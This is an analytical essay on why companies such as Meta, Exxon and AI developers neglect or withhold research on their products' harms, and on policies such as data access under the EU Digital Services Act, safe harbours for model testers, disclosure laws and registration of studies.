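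A separate team has one advantage that is hard to reproduce in a product group. Its members can spend a year on a question that no current product depends on, and their manager won't lose a bonus if the answer delays a launch. A specialist who reports to the person in charge of the launch may find it easier to fix a small problem but harder to say that the product shouldn't exist. The warning about Bing Image Creator was partly an argument that the product shouldn't exist.

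The evidence doesn't show whether separate safety teams or embedded specialists work better overall. Companies that reorganised were also growing fast, cutting costs or rushing to release products, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't isolate the effect of reorganising. A company could learn more by recording each safety recommendation, whether a separate team or an embedded specialist made it, how serious the problem was, and whether managers followed the advice. Without a record of seriousness, an embedded specialist who secured 50 small changes would look more effective than a team that stopped one dangerous release.

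### Which questions survived

Technical alignment work continued through every reorganisation at OpenAI, and work on content filters and other model safety tools did well at Meta. Broad ethical review and preparation for effects on society did much worse, although Microsoft kept its central office and OpenAI kept its economists.

The research that survived mostly helps companies build products they can sell, which matches the incentives Delaney and colleagues describe. The research that shrank usually ends in advice, such as a warning to a designer or a proposal for regulation, and managers who don't intend to follow that advice can save money by not requesting it.

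Avoidance can explain part of this pattern, because advice of that kind can lose a company money or limit what it can do. But the closures offer little direct evidence of it. Twitter published its embarrassing result about politicians while the team existed, and a new owner closed the team while cutting half the workforce. At Microsoft, managers seem to have been in a hurry. Either haste or fear could lead a company to neglect ethics and close such a team.

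The division-of-labour explanation fits OpenAI's AGI Readiness team best, since Brundage wanted to do his research outside the company and OpenAI offered to support it. He hadn't decided whether to accept because he worried that the support might compromise his independence. The explanation doesn't fit Twitter, which closed its team and then restricted the data that outside researchers needed.

Sincere concern about catastrophes would explain why OpenAI kept technical alignment and dropped broader questions, but not why it denied its Superalignment team the chips. It also can't explain the closures at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta, whose leaders gave no sign of moving people from ethics to catastrophic risks. How commercially useful a team's work was accounts for more of the closures than any of the three explanations.

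## Risks studied inside companies and played down in public

Exxon and Meta learned a good deal about the harm their products could cause, but made more reassuring statements in public. Such cases are better evidence of avoidance than a missing paper, because anyone who has the documents can compare those statements with the findings. If a company closes a research team instead, it may never learn what the team would have found.

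### Exxon's climate projections

In 2015, journalists found internal memos showing that Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could cause global warming with "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". But a memo can mention a risk that its author barely believes in. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested how good the company's science was by comparing the warming projections that Exxon's scientists recorded in internal documents and journal articles between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed.

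The researchers compared projected and actual temperatures over time. They made a second comparison that adjusted for how much greenhouse gas had built up, so that a projection wasn't judged inaccurate because its author had misjudged future demand for coal. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on how they counted. The average projection was about 0.2°C of warming per decade, and Exxon's scientists did at least as well as those at universities and government agencies.

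Exxon's own data contradicted its public statements on several points, according to the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023).

| Subject | What Exxon's scientists concluded | What the company told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Models could predict warming, and theirs did | Chief executive Lee Raymond said in 1999 that projections relied on "completely unproven climate models" |
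| Global cooling | No ice age was coming | It promoted the idea of global cooling |
| When people could measure human-caused warming | Around 2000, give or take five years | It professed not to know when, or whether, this would happen |

Exxon's scientists published part of this work in journals, so a count of papers would have made the company look fairly open. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes found that about four-fifths of Exxon's journal articles and internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming, but only 12 percent of its opinion-style advertisements in the New York Times did.

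ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. In 2019, a New York judge cleared it of misleading shareholders about the costs of climate change, although he wrote that the case was about securities fraud, not climate change. A better defence would be that nobody in 1982 could know which projections would turn out right. That would justify some public caution about how fast the world would warm, but not talk of global cooling, which the company's scientists had rejected.

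### Instagram and teenage girls

In autumn 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), leaked some of the company's internal studies. In the best-known finding, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. That March, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health.

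Meta's researchers had used group discussions, diaries and surveys, and mostly asked teenagers how they thought Instagram affected them. Their answers can't establish a cause, because a girl who is unhappy with her body might use Instagram more and also be quicker to blame it. Meta objected that some of the research involved only about 40 teenagers, and that the 32 percent figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. If half of all girls felt that way, the figure would equal 16 percent of all girls. Meta added that for 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, all except body image, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

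These are good reasons to read the studies cautiously, but Meta could have published the studies and included these caveats. Instead, Zuckerberg told the public about the benefits, and the findings on body image came out in a leak.

### The study of people who stopped using Facebook

Meta had also run a study that came closer to showing cause and effect. In 2020, its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on "Project Mercury", which found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that the study came to light in November 2025, through court filings by American school districts that are suing Meta. The districts say Meta shut the research down instead of publishing it.

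The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. That answer may have been literally true, since the quoted results concern Facebook users in general. But a lawmaker would hardly have guessed from it that Meta had just run an experiment on Facebook and depression.

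Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that Project Mercury was only a pilot. He said it was meant to find a way around expectation effects, in which people who believe Facebook is bad for them feel better after quitting because they expect to. Legal Reader quotes him as saying that the pilot didn't manage this, "and that is the reason this study did not continue".

Expectation effects are a problem for every study that asks people to quit Facebook, including one that Meta helped with, because participants know they have quit. Drug trials can address this by giving half the patients a dummy pill, but these studies have no equivalent. Before the 2020 election, economists led by Hunt Allcott paid thousands of people to leave Facebook for six weeks and compared them with people who left for one week. The longer break improved their emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a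 typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

The economists published this result in 2025, with Meta employees among their co-authors. So Meta let outsiders report an awkward finding much like the one it had withheld, though five years after the experiment. The small effect suggests that Project Mercury had not found severe harm to the typical user. Meta could probably have published the pilot and explained its weakness with little damage to itself.

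### Virtual-reality research

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company had controlled and sometimes blocked research on its virtual-reality headsets. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes a survey in which 44 percent of headset users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. Rudeness was the most common complaint, at 39 percent, so many of these experiences may have been mild. But 14 percent reported physical sexual advances in virtual reality, and 47 percent of women said the harm had caused them anxiety or stress, compared with 23 percent of men.

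Sattizahn says Meta then told him to describe the harm as an industry-wide problem and not to single out Meta. It also removed the questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to have. His statement doesn't give the number of people surveyed or the exact questions, which readers would need to judge the percentages.

In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage says Meta would not let her find out what share of children in virtual reality experienced bullying, sexual assault or requests for nude photographs. She had seen these things happen, and parents and teenagers had told her about them.

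In April 2023, Meta, which had publicly promised to make child safety a priority, announced that it would open Horizon Worlds, its main social app for headsets, to users as young as 13. That month, Sattizahn and a colleague visited a family in Germany, where a teenage boy told them that adults had repeatedly propositioned his younger brother, who was under 10. The two researchers say their boss ordered them to delete the recording and their notes. The Washington Post's *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025) reports that Meta's internal write-up mentioned German families' fear of grooming but left out the boy's claim.

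Meta neither confirmed nor disputed the deletion. It said privacy law requires companies to erase information about children under 13 if a parent hasn't consented to its collection. Sattizahn says the mother had signed a consent form. Even if Meta was right about the law, it could have kept a record that a participant had reported adults propositioning a young child, without any details that identified the family.

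In 2023, a Meta researcher told a company lawyer that parents kept mentioning children who used the family headset. The lawyer replied in writing that "we should avoid collection of research data that indicates that there are U13s", meaning children under 13, in virtual reality, "due to regulatory concerns". Meta told the Post that she was only helping him keep to the approved purpose of his study. But she began the advice with "in general", which suggests that it applied to more than one study.

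Meta and its former staff also disagree about why the company cancelled Project Horton, a study with a $1 million budget that would have examined how to establish users' real ages. Meta says it was already developing parental controls and a feature asking users to confirm their birthdays. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, a set of written answers to the Senate, Savage (2025) responds that Meta approved the study after releasing the parental controls, so the controls can't have made it unnecessary. The birthday feature was also a weak substitute, because only 41 percent of the headset users asked to confirm their age gave the same date of birth as before.

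### What the courts have decided

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams reviewed four internal Meta documents in a lawsuit by the District of Columbia. She wrote in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their work on teenagers to reduce the company's liability. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023. Meta, however, says its lawyers advise researchers but never edit their results. In October 2021, its president of global affairs had denied that the company commissions research and then brushes it "under the carpet" because it dislikes the results.

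The documents are messages in which researchers pass on the lawyers' advice. The researchers may have simplified it, but Meta did not challenge the messages' accuracy. Conversations with lawyers are normally confidential, but Williams ordered Meta to hand over the messages because she found probable cause to believe it had used the advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She stressed that she had not decided whether it had done so.

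Meta disagreed with the ruling and said it had not deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. This denial could be true even if researchers left findings out of a report. Business groups argued in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) that the ruling threatens routine legal advice on avoiding lawsuits.

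Other courts have ruled both for and against Meta. In January 2026, a federal judge in California decided that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In July, the District's appeals court refused to overturn the order against Meta (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026). The appeals court looked only for a clear and indisputable error, so it didn't decide whether Williams was right.

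In the largest case, a coalition of states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to keep children hooked and of lying about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The two sides settled eight days later, before a verdict, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* adds that she raised concerns at the hearing about how Meta was handling the confidentiality of legal advice.

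Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion over ten years and at most $17.2 billion, and it admits no wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) puts the main guaranteed payment at about $1.17 billion a year, an amount Meta earns from advertising in less than two days.

The settlement bars Meta from making misleading statements about how well its safety features for teenagers work. This term addresses the gap between research and public statements most directly, but it is one of the weaker ones. It covers only future statements, the states can enforce it only if most members of a six-office committee agree, and the independent auditor won't check it. Meta also announced a foundation that would give researchers data from users who consent. The foundation is not part of the settlement, so Meta could drop it without breaking the agreement.

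The settlement does not resolve the claims of the school districts or private individuals, so more research may still come out, and some of it may be from companies other than Meta. In October 2025, lawyers in a California case displayed YouTube documents acknowledging that people who watch videos for a quick lift in mood can become addicted, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025).

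### Whether Meta did less research after the leak

After Haugen's leak, Zuckerberg wrote that "we're going to keep doing research because it's the right thing to do". He said other companies tended not to examine their own products too closely, for fear of finding "something that could be held against you", and that he was resisting this tendency.

Six weeks later, Meta's lawyers gave the virtual-reality researchers a slide presentation on sensitive subjects, including children, race and harassment. They suggested doing the most sensitive research under legal privilege, with lawyers copied into every email and reviewing every finding. They also told researchers to avoid words such as "illegal" and "not compliant". In January 2023 they advised researchers to reword questions likely to draw out users' "negative experiences or safety concerns".

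A company that feared the legal penalty for knowing about a danger would want to use privilege to make its findings less likely to come out, and to reword its research questions so that it was less likely to have such findings. If other courts follow Judge Williams, privilege will offer less protection, which could make companies more likely to avoid asking about dangers.

The slides and memos therefore support the researchers' testimony that the leak changed how Meta did research, but they don't show that Meta did less of it. Meta had no researcher dedicated to studying whether its virtual-reality software was safe for children until it gave Savage that job in 2022, after the leak and eight years after it bought the headset maker Oculus. Savage says she couldn't ask the most important questions.

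Meta's main evidence that it continued this research is that it has approved almost 180 virtual-reality studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being, since 2022. Savage points out that Meta also approved Project Horton but never carried it out. She says the number of studies matters less than what researchers could ask and whether anyone acted on the answers. Meta gave no figure for the years before the leak, so the number can't show whether research rose or fell.

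A fair test of the leak's effect would compare how the number of studies on sensitive and ordinary subjects changed after it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Meta finished 100 studies on ordinary subjects and 40 on sensitive ones in the year before the leak, then 120 and 30 in the year after. If the sensitive studies had grown at the same rate as the ordinary ones, there would have been 48, so the leak would seem to have prevented 18 studies. Some of the data for this comparison exists. In a September 2025 letter, senators investigating Meta asked for every research application involving minors under its "Social Issues Protocol", with the reasons for any rejection (U.S. Senate, 2025).

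Meta also announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022, a month before it cancelled Project Horton, which Savage's boss blamed on the budget. The Federal Trade Commission had begun asking about children's data in March 2022, which would have made lawyers cautious even if Haugen had never leaked anything. Still, the leak seems to have mattered more than the lawsuits at first, because the lawyers' slides came almost a year before the courts combined the cases against social media companies.

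Exxon can't help answer the question, since its scientists had made their projections long before journalists found the memos.

### How far this applies to AI companies

The evidence applies most directly to Meta, which is itself a frontier AI company. In their letter, the senators mention a December 2023 Meta survey in which parents asked for more safeguards on generative AI for children. Reuters reported in January 2026 that New Mexico's filings in its lawsuit against Meta quoted safety staff who had warned in 2024 about AI companions having romantic conversations with minors. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively.

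OpenAI and Anthropic have somewhat different incentives from Meta, which earns more from advertising the longer people stay on its apps. A subscriber who talks to a chatbot for longer pays nothing extra and uses more computing power. But a company that sells subscriptions still wants people to renew, and Anthropic found that users gave more thumbs-ups than average to the conversations most likely to distort their beliefs or judgement.

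A lawsuit also doesn't always silence a company. The parents of a teenager who killed himself sued OpenAI in August 2025, and two months later the company published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. It must have known that future plaintiffs would quote them. Meta did the opposite after the leak, at least in virtual reality. OpenAI may have been more willing to publish because it could announce an improved model along with the bad news.

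Exxon is a poor comparison for the most severe risks from AI. Exxon's executives played down a danger that its scientists took seriously, while the heads of several AI companies publicly warn about catastrophe. The closest match so far is Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research, which was a little milder than its private one. That gap is tiny compared with Exxon's, and Anthropic let METR reveal it.

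None of these AI cases includes a finished study like Project Mercury that a company kept from the public. Florida's claim that OpenAI suppressed safety warnings is still an allegation, and the New Mexico documents contain staff warnings, not measurements. But it is too early to conclude much from this, because Project Mercury became public about three years after the courts combined the social media cases. If Florida's lawsuit, filed in June 2026, takes as long, comparable documents about ChatGPT would appear around the middle of 2029.

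## Policies to get the missing research done

Lawsuits can reveal hidden research, but they take years and can't produce a study that nobody did. Other policies could work sooner, though each addresses only some of the reasons research is missing. For example, an economist with access to usage data still needs a salary, and a grant won't make a company release a study it has already suppressed.

### What outside researchers lack

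Outsiders who want to fill the gaps mostly lack usage data, access to models, computing power, money and legal protection. Data is the hardest to replace. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold users' conversations, reports of safety failures, the examples used to adjust a model's behaviour, and internal test results.

A company that shares data voluntarily can stop. Twitter did, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check whether protections such as those in Meta's settlement with the American states work.

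Outside researchers can question a released chatbot, but few get to test a version without safeguards or examine the model's internal workings. Training a comparable model is too expensive for most universities. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* cites evidence that some faults, such as toxic language, may become evident only in larger models. It also reports that nearly 70 percent of people with AI doctorates choose jobs in industry, so universities need money for salaries as well as chips.

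Researchers often need data before they can win a grant, but they need a grant to pay for the time and legal help it takes to get the data, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025). A policy that provides only money or only data may therefore do little for researchers who have neither.

### Giving researchers usage data

Strauss and colleagues propose treating records of AI use like data on financial trades, with different levels of access for different people. For high-risk uses, a company would supply event logs with random noise added to hide individuals, a record of the steps the system took, and a description of the model's version, training and known limitations. A researcher could combine these to find out, for example, whether flattery increased after a particular update. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors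 would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

Access to companies' records would let outside researchers study questions that companies never study and redo studies whose results companies keep to themselves. Strauss and colleagues think companies could set this up with minimal effort, since they already collect the records. That is probably too optimistic, as Anthropic found even its pilot with three outside groups slow and expensive. The records also don't show what users did afterwards.

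The closest working model is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public. For internal data, they must apply to a national regulator, which can order the company to provide it. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most of these cases because most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions for getting internal data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, show that they need it, study a "systemic risk" in the EU or the measures against it, and publish their results free of charge.

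Article 40 will soon apply to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the announcement *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers could then request data on the subjects that critics say companies neglect, since the risks the law covers include harm to children and to users' mental well-being.

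It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the EU's Digital Services Act covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, but most conversations don't involve a web search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators disagree, a researcher might get data on which news sites ChatGPT cites but not on what lonely people tell it. Access to public data won't fill this gap, because most chatbot conversations are private.

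The internal-data route has a poor record so far. The European Commission published the detailed rules in July 2025, and applications opened that October. Regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, some about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September they had approved none, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). One of the first requests came from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search instead of only reading the AI summary. In 2026, the law firm Matheson expected the Irish regulator to issue its first order soon.

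*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how a team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, applied for TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 election. They submitted the application on the day the portal opened and were rejected about 80 working days later for failing five of the seven conditions. One was proving that they were university researchers, which they failed because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, which few researchers can easily do.

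Goanta and Iamnitchi don't want regulators to approve every application, though, and they accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. Some of the delay also comes from applicants and regulators still learning a new procedure. If regulators still haven't approved any applications by the time researchers can request data about ChatGPT, it will be harder to blame the delay on inexperience.

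Even an approved researcher has to trust that the company's data is complete. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested this for the public data that TikTok and Meta provide to researchers. They ran one invented account on TikTok and one on Instagram during election campaigns and recorded everything the platforms sent those accounts, more than 4,000 posts in total. They then looked for the same posts in the official research tools. Up to about half of the posts and up to 83 percent of the accompanying information were missing. The accounts mostly followed political content, so the gaps might be smaller for other content, and both companies have since changed their rules on what counts as public.

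Regulators have begun to act against companies that don't give researchers enough access. The European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for this failure, and made preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta.

Nobody can record other people's conversations with ChatGPT in this way, but volunteers could donate their own. Suppose 50 people each gave a regulator one conversation, and the regulator checked whether all 50 were in the company's database for researchers. If the company had left out a random 10 percent of conversations, the chance of finding all 50 would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

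### Protecting people who test models

Outsiders can test a chatbot without usage data, but doing so may break the company's rules. To find out whether it gives instructions for suicide, a researcher has to ask for them, and the company may close her account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith and reporting flaws responsibly. To keep out criminals posing as researchers, companies could let universities or other independent bodies vet people who apply for this protection.

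The second promise may matter more than the first. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI testers from the law against bypassing digital locks. It concluded that the testers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own services, not from that law.

Companies have only partly adopted the idea. Their older promises to security researchers mostly cover ordinary software bugs, such as password leaks, rather than a model's harmful answers. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who find flaws, published standard wording for AI research in January 2026, but each company decides whether to use it.

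The most detailed promise is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety chapter, signatories give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days after learning of them.

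This covers only evaluators the company has accepted, and only severe risks that affect society widely. The code lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. A psychologist testing whether a chatbot encourages eating disorders might not qualify.

A company's promise also can't protect a tester from criminal law. In most countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children, even to check whether a model will produce them. In November 2025, Britain's government proposed letting authorised testers run such checks. Even when testers are protected, their tests don't measure how many users have been harmed.

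### What disclosure laws require

New laws make companies disclose more, but often only to governments. Partnership on AI warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly involve private disclosure, which it considers not enough to earn the public's trust. The table shows the main rules as adopted in 2024 and 2025.

| Rule | What a company must disclose | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents on each general-purpose model, including its known or estimated energy use | The EU's AI Office, if it asks |
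| EU code of practice | A safety plan and a risk report for each of the most capable models | The AI Office. The public gets summaries where these help to assess or reduce the risk |
| EU data-centre rules | Energy and water use of each data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Governments and the Commission. The public sees only totals |
| California's SB 53 | A safety plan, and a report on each new frontier model | The public, with some redactions |
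| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company | The state's emergency services office |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes it harder to soften a safety report. It applies in full to developers with revenues above $500 million a year. But it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so 1,000 suicides that a chatbot contributed to one at a time would not count.

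The EU's code goes somewhat further by requiring companies that sign it to report serious incidents involving their most capable models, including serious harm to a person's mental health. These reports could reveal cases that would otherwise stay private, but they can't show how common a harm is. Companies that look harder will also find more incidents, so their models may appear more dangerous than those of less careful companies.

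Only a duty to investigate addresses questions that nobody at a company has studied. The DSA includes such a duty, requiring the largest services to assess their risks every year and pay for an independent audit. OpenAI will have to do this for ChatGPT. The resulting reports may be hard to read. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found the latest reports from companies such as Meta and TikTok so long and legalistic that they built an AI tool to search them. A company could also meet the duty with a shallow study, unless the regulator specifies a method.

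As signed in October 2025, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The state will publish the figures. Outsiders could then follow one company's referrals over time, as long as the company didn't change how it detected a crisis, though the figures wouldn't measure how many people were harmed.

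Governments could help research on AI's energy use a lot by publishing figures that companies already have to record. The AI Office can ask for a model's energy use, but researchers can't. A short annual statement of each company's total electricity use for AI, with separate figures for developing models and answering users, would settle several of the disputes over Google's energy figure for its median prompt, while revealing little about how any particular model works.

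None of these rules requires a company to study its effect on employment, the treatment of data workers or the effect of its releases on rivals. Lawmakers would have to add those subjects explicitly. They could start with pay and hours for data workers, and for the AI race they could require a confidential record of why the company chose each release date.

### Paying for research without controlling it

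Public money is the simplest way to support research on questions that companies understaff. Governments already provide some computing power. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, with chips and other help from public agencies and companies including Nvidia and OpenAI. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Both programs could help a university examine how models work, but they would do little for an economist who needs payroll records and a research assistant.

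AI companies also pay for outside research, but OpenAI and Anthropic choose which projects their economics programmes fund. Companies could instead provide the money and let somebody else choose. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a research fund along these lines, the Alignment Project, with support from several companies, though it covers only alignment.

The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, has used such an arrangement since 1980. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers have normally each paid about half of its core budget. In 1980, regulators and manufacturers were arguing over the health effects of exhaust fumes, and neither side trusted the other's studies. A 1977 law had also made manufacturers responsible for showing that new emission controls did not create unreasonable health risks, so they needed evidence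 that the EPA would accept.

The institute has an independent board, and neither sponsor runs it. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the research, and a second committee, which has no part in choosing the projects, reviews the results. The institute publishes each study with its review, whether or not the sponsors like the findings, and doesn't recommend policies.

Its best-known project dealt with a problem similar to the one AI researchers face. In the 1990s, two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the EPA used them to justify stricter limits. Industry groups demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. The institute arranged for an independent team to analyse the original records without making them public, and in 2000 the team reported that it had largely confirmed the findings.

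A similar institute for AI could hold usage data from several companies and let approved researchers analyse it on the institute's computers. This would suit questions about emotional dependence, because outsiders need the data to study them and readers distrust the companies. A study of five chatbots would also do less damage to any one company's reputation than a study the company publishes alone about its own product.

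The comparison is imperfect because scientists can measure exhaust fumes without a carmaker's permission, but they can't study private conversations unless the AI company cooperates. An AI institute would need a legal right to data, or contracts that a company couldn't cancel after a bad result. It would also need secure funding, because either sponsor could threaten to withdraw its half.

A compulsory levy would make a company's threats less effective. Since April 2025, gambling companies in Britain have had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings. A fifth of the money goes to research, managed by the national research funding agency, and most of the rest pays for treatment and prevention. The levy replaced voluntary donations, which critics thought gave the industry too much influence. If AI companies together earned $100 billion a year, a 0.1 percent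 levy would raise $100 million.

Someone still has to choose which questions a levy will fund, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow may avoid the most awkward ones. That is a reason to let a body like the Health Effects Institute choose instead of a ministry. Even then, the levy would not make a company publish a study it had already finished and kept secret.

### Registering studies and protecting witnesses

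Medicine had a similar problem with unpublished results, because a drug company could run several trials and publish only the ones that went well. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in a public database before enrolling patients. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for most trials of drugs and medical devices in the United States. For many of these trials, it also required the people running them to report the results, usually within a year of completion. Anyone can therefore see that a trial took place and whether its results are missing.

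Registration also makes it harder to soften a result. Researchers must say in advance what they will measure, so readers can tell if they later swap a disappointing outcome for a better one. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of those published before 2000, when the public register opened, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of 25 published later. Treatments and other factors also changed over this period, so registration may not explain the whole fall, but new treatments are unlikely to have become that much worse.

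Enforcement has been much weaker than the law. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials due to report results, 41 percent had reported on time and 64 percent had reported at all. Regulators could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone. Still, DeVito's team could identify the missing trials, and nobody can do that for missing AI studies.

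A register for AI companies would list each study's question, main measure and expected completion date. Meta's Project Mercury would have appeared on it in 2020, and researchers could have asked for the results years before the lawsuit. A company worried about revealing its product plans could file its entry under seal for a year, after which it would become public.

A register suits AI research less well than medical research. A drug company needs permission to test a new drug on patients, so the regulator knows about the trial, but an analyst at an AI company can search a million conversations in an afternoon without telling anyone outside. Companies also run thousands of small product experiments, such as changes to a button, and a register that listed them all would be useless. Lawmakers could limit the register to studies of named harms, such as dependence or self-harm, and to experiments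 that follow the same users for more than a week. Some staff would still disguise a sensitive study by giving it a harmless name.

Catching them would depend partly on witnesses. SB 53 bans retaliation against certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But it covers only staff whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and the dangers must again be catastrophic. It would not protect an economist with an unpublished study of layoffs. The EU's whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and American senators introduced a wider bill in May 2025.

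Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct or serious danger, but withholding an unflattering study is usually legal, so an employee who reports it may not be protected. A law requiring companies to register their studies and publish the results would partly fix this, because an employee who reported a missing study would then be reporting illegal conduct.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

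People tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend, so privacy is a serious objection to sharing usage data. Such data can be misused, as when an academic collected data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

Companies can often answer a researcher's question without releasing any conversations. Partnership on AI concludes that companies that host their own models can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. One method is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a total so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in it. If each user can change a count by at most one, a common setting shifts the total by about one or two people. That error makes no difference to an estimate of 350,000 users in crisis, but it obscures a count of three.

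The method works less well for research that follows individuals over time. Each new question about the same person weakens the privacy protection, so a six-month study of growing dependence would need more noise or fewer questions. For such studies, it would be better to ask users for consent or have approved researchers work inside a secure facility, although the most dependent users may be the least likely to consent.

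Trade secrets need a different kind of protection. Under the DSA, a company has 15 days to object that a request would expose confidential information or weaken its security, and it must suggest another way to meet the request. SB 53 lets companies redact their public reports, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. They must also keep the full version for five years. These compromises are sensible because a regulator can check a company's reasons for withholding information without making that information public.

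Companies sometimes exaggerate how sensitive their data is. According to Bruns, Weller said that platforms had called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling it to customers. But AI companies do have real secrets, and a rival could learn a lot from a detailed record of how a new model was trained. Most of the neglected questions, such as those about loneliness, can be studied without that record, though an auditor searching a model for a hidden loyalty needs the training code.

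Security matters most for tests that reveal how to misuse a model. A paper on getting past safeguards against biological weapons could help an attacker before the company has fixed the flaw. A short delay in publication deals with most such cases, provided the company can't keep extending it. Auditors with access to unreleased models also become targets for thieves and foreign governments, so they need security close to the company's own, which will exclude some small research groups.

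### A safe harbour for companies' own research

The remaining objection is that forced disclosure may discourage companies from studying their products at all. Registration, access to internal records and better whistleblower protection could all have this effect, because each makes a hidden finding more likely to come out.

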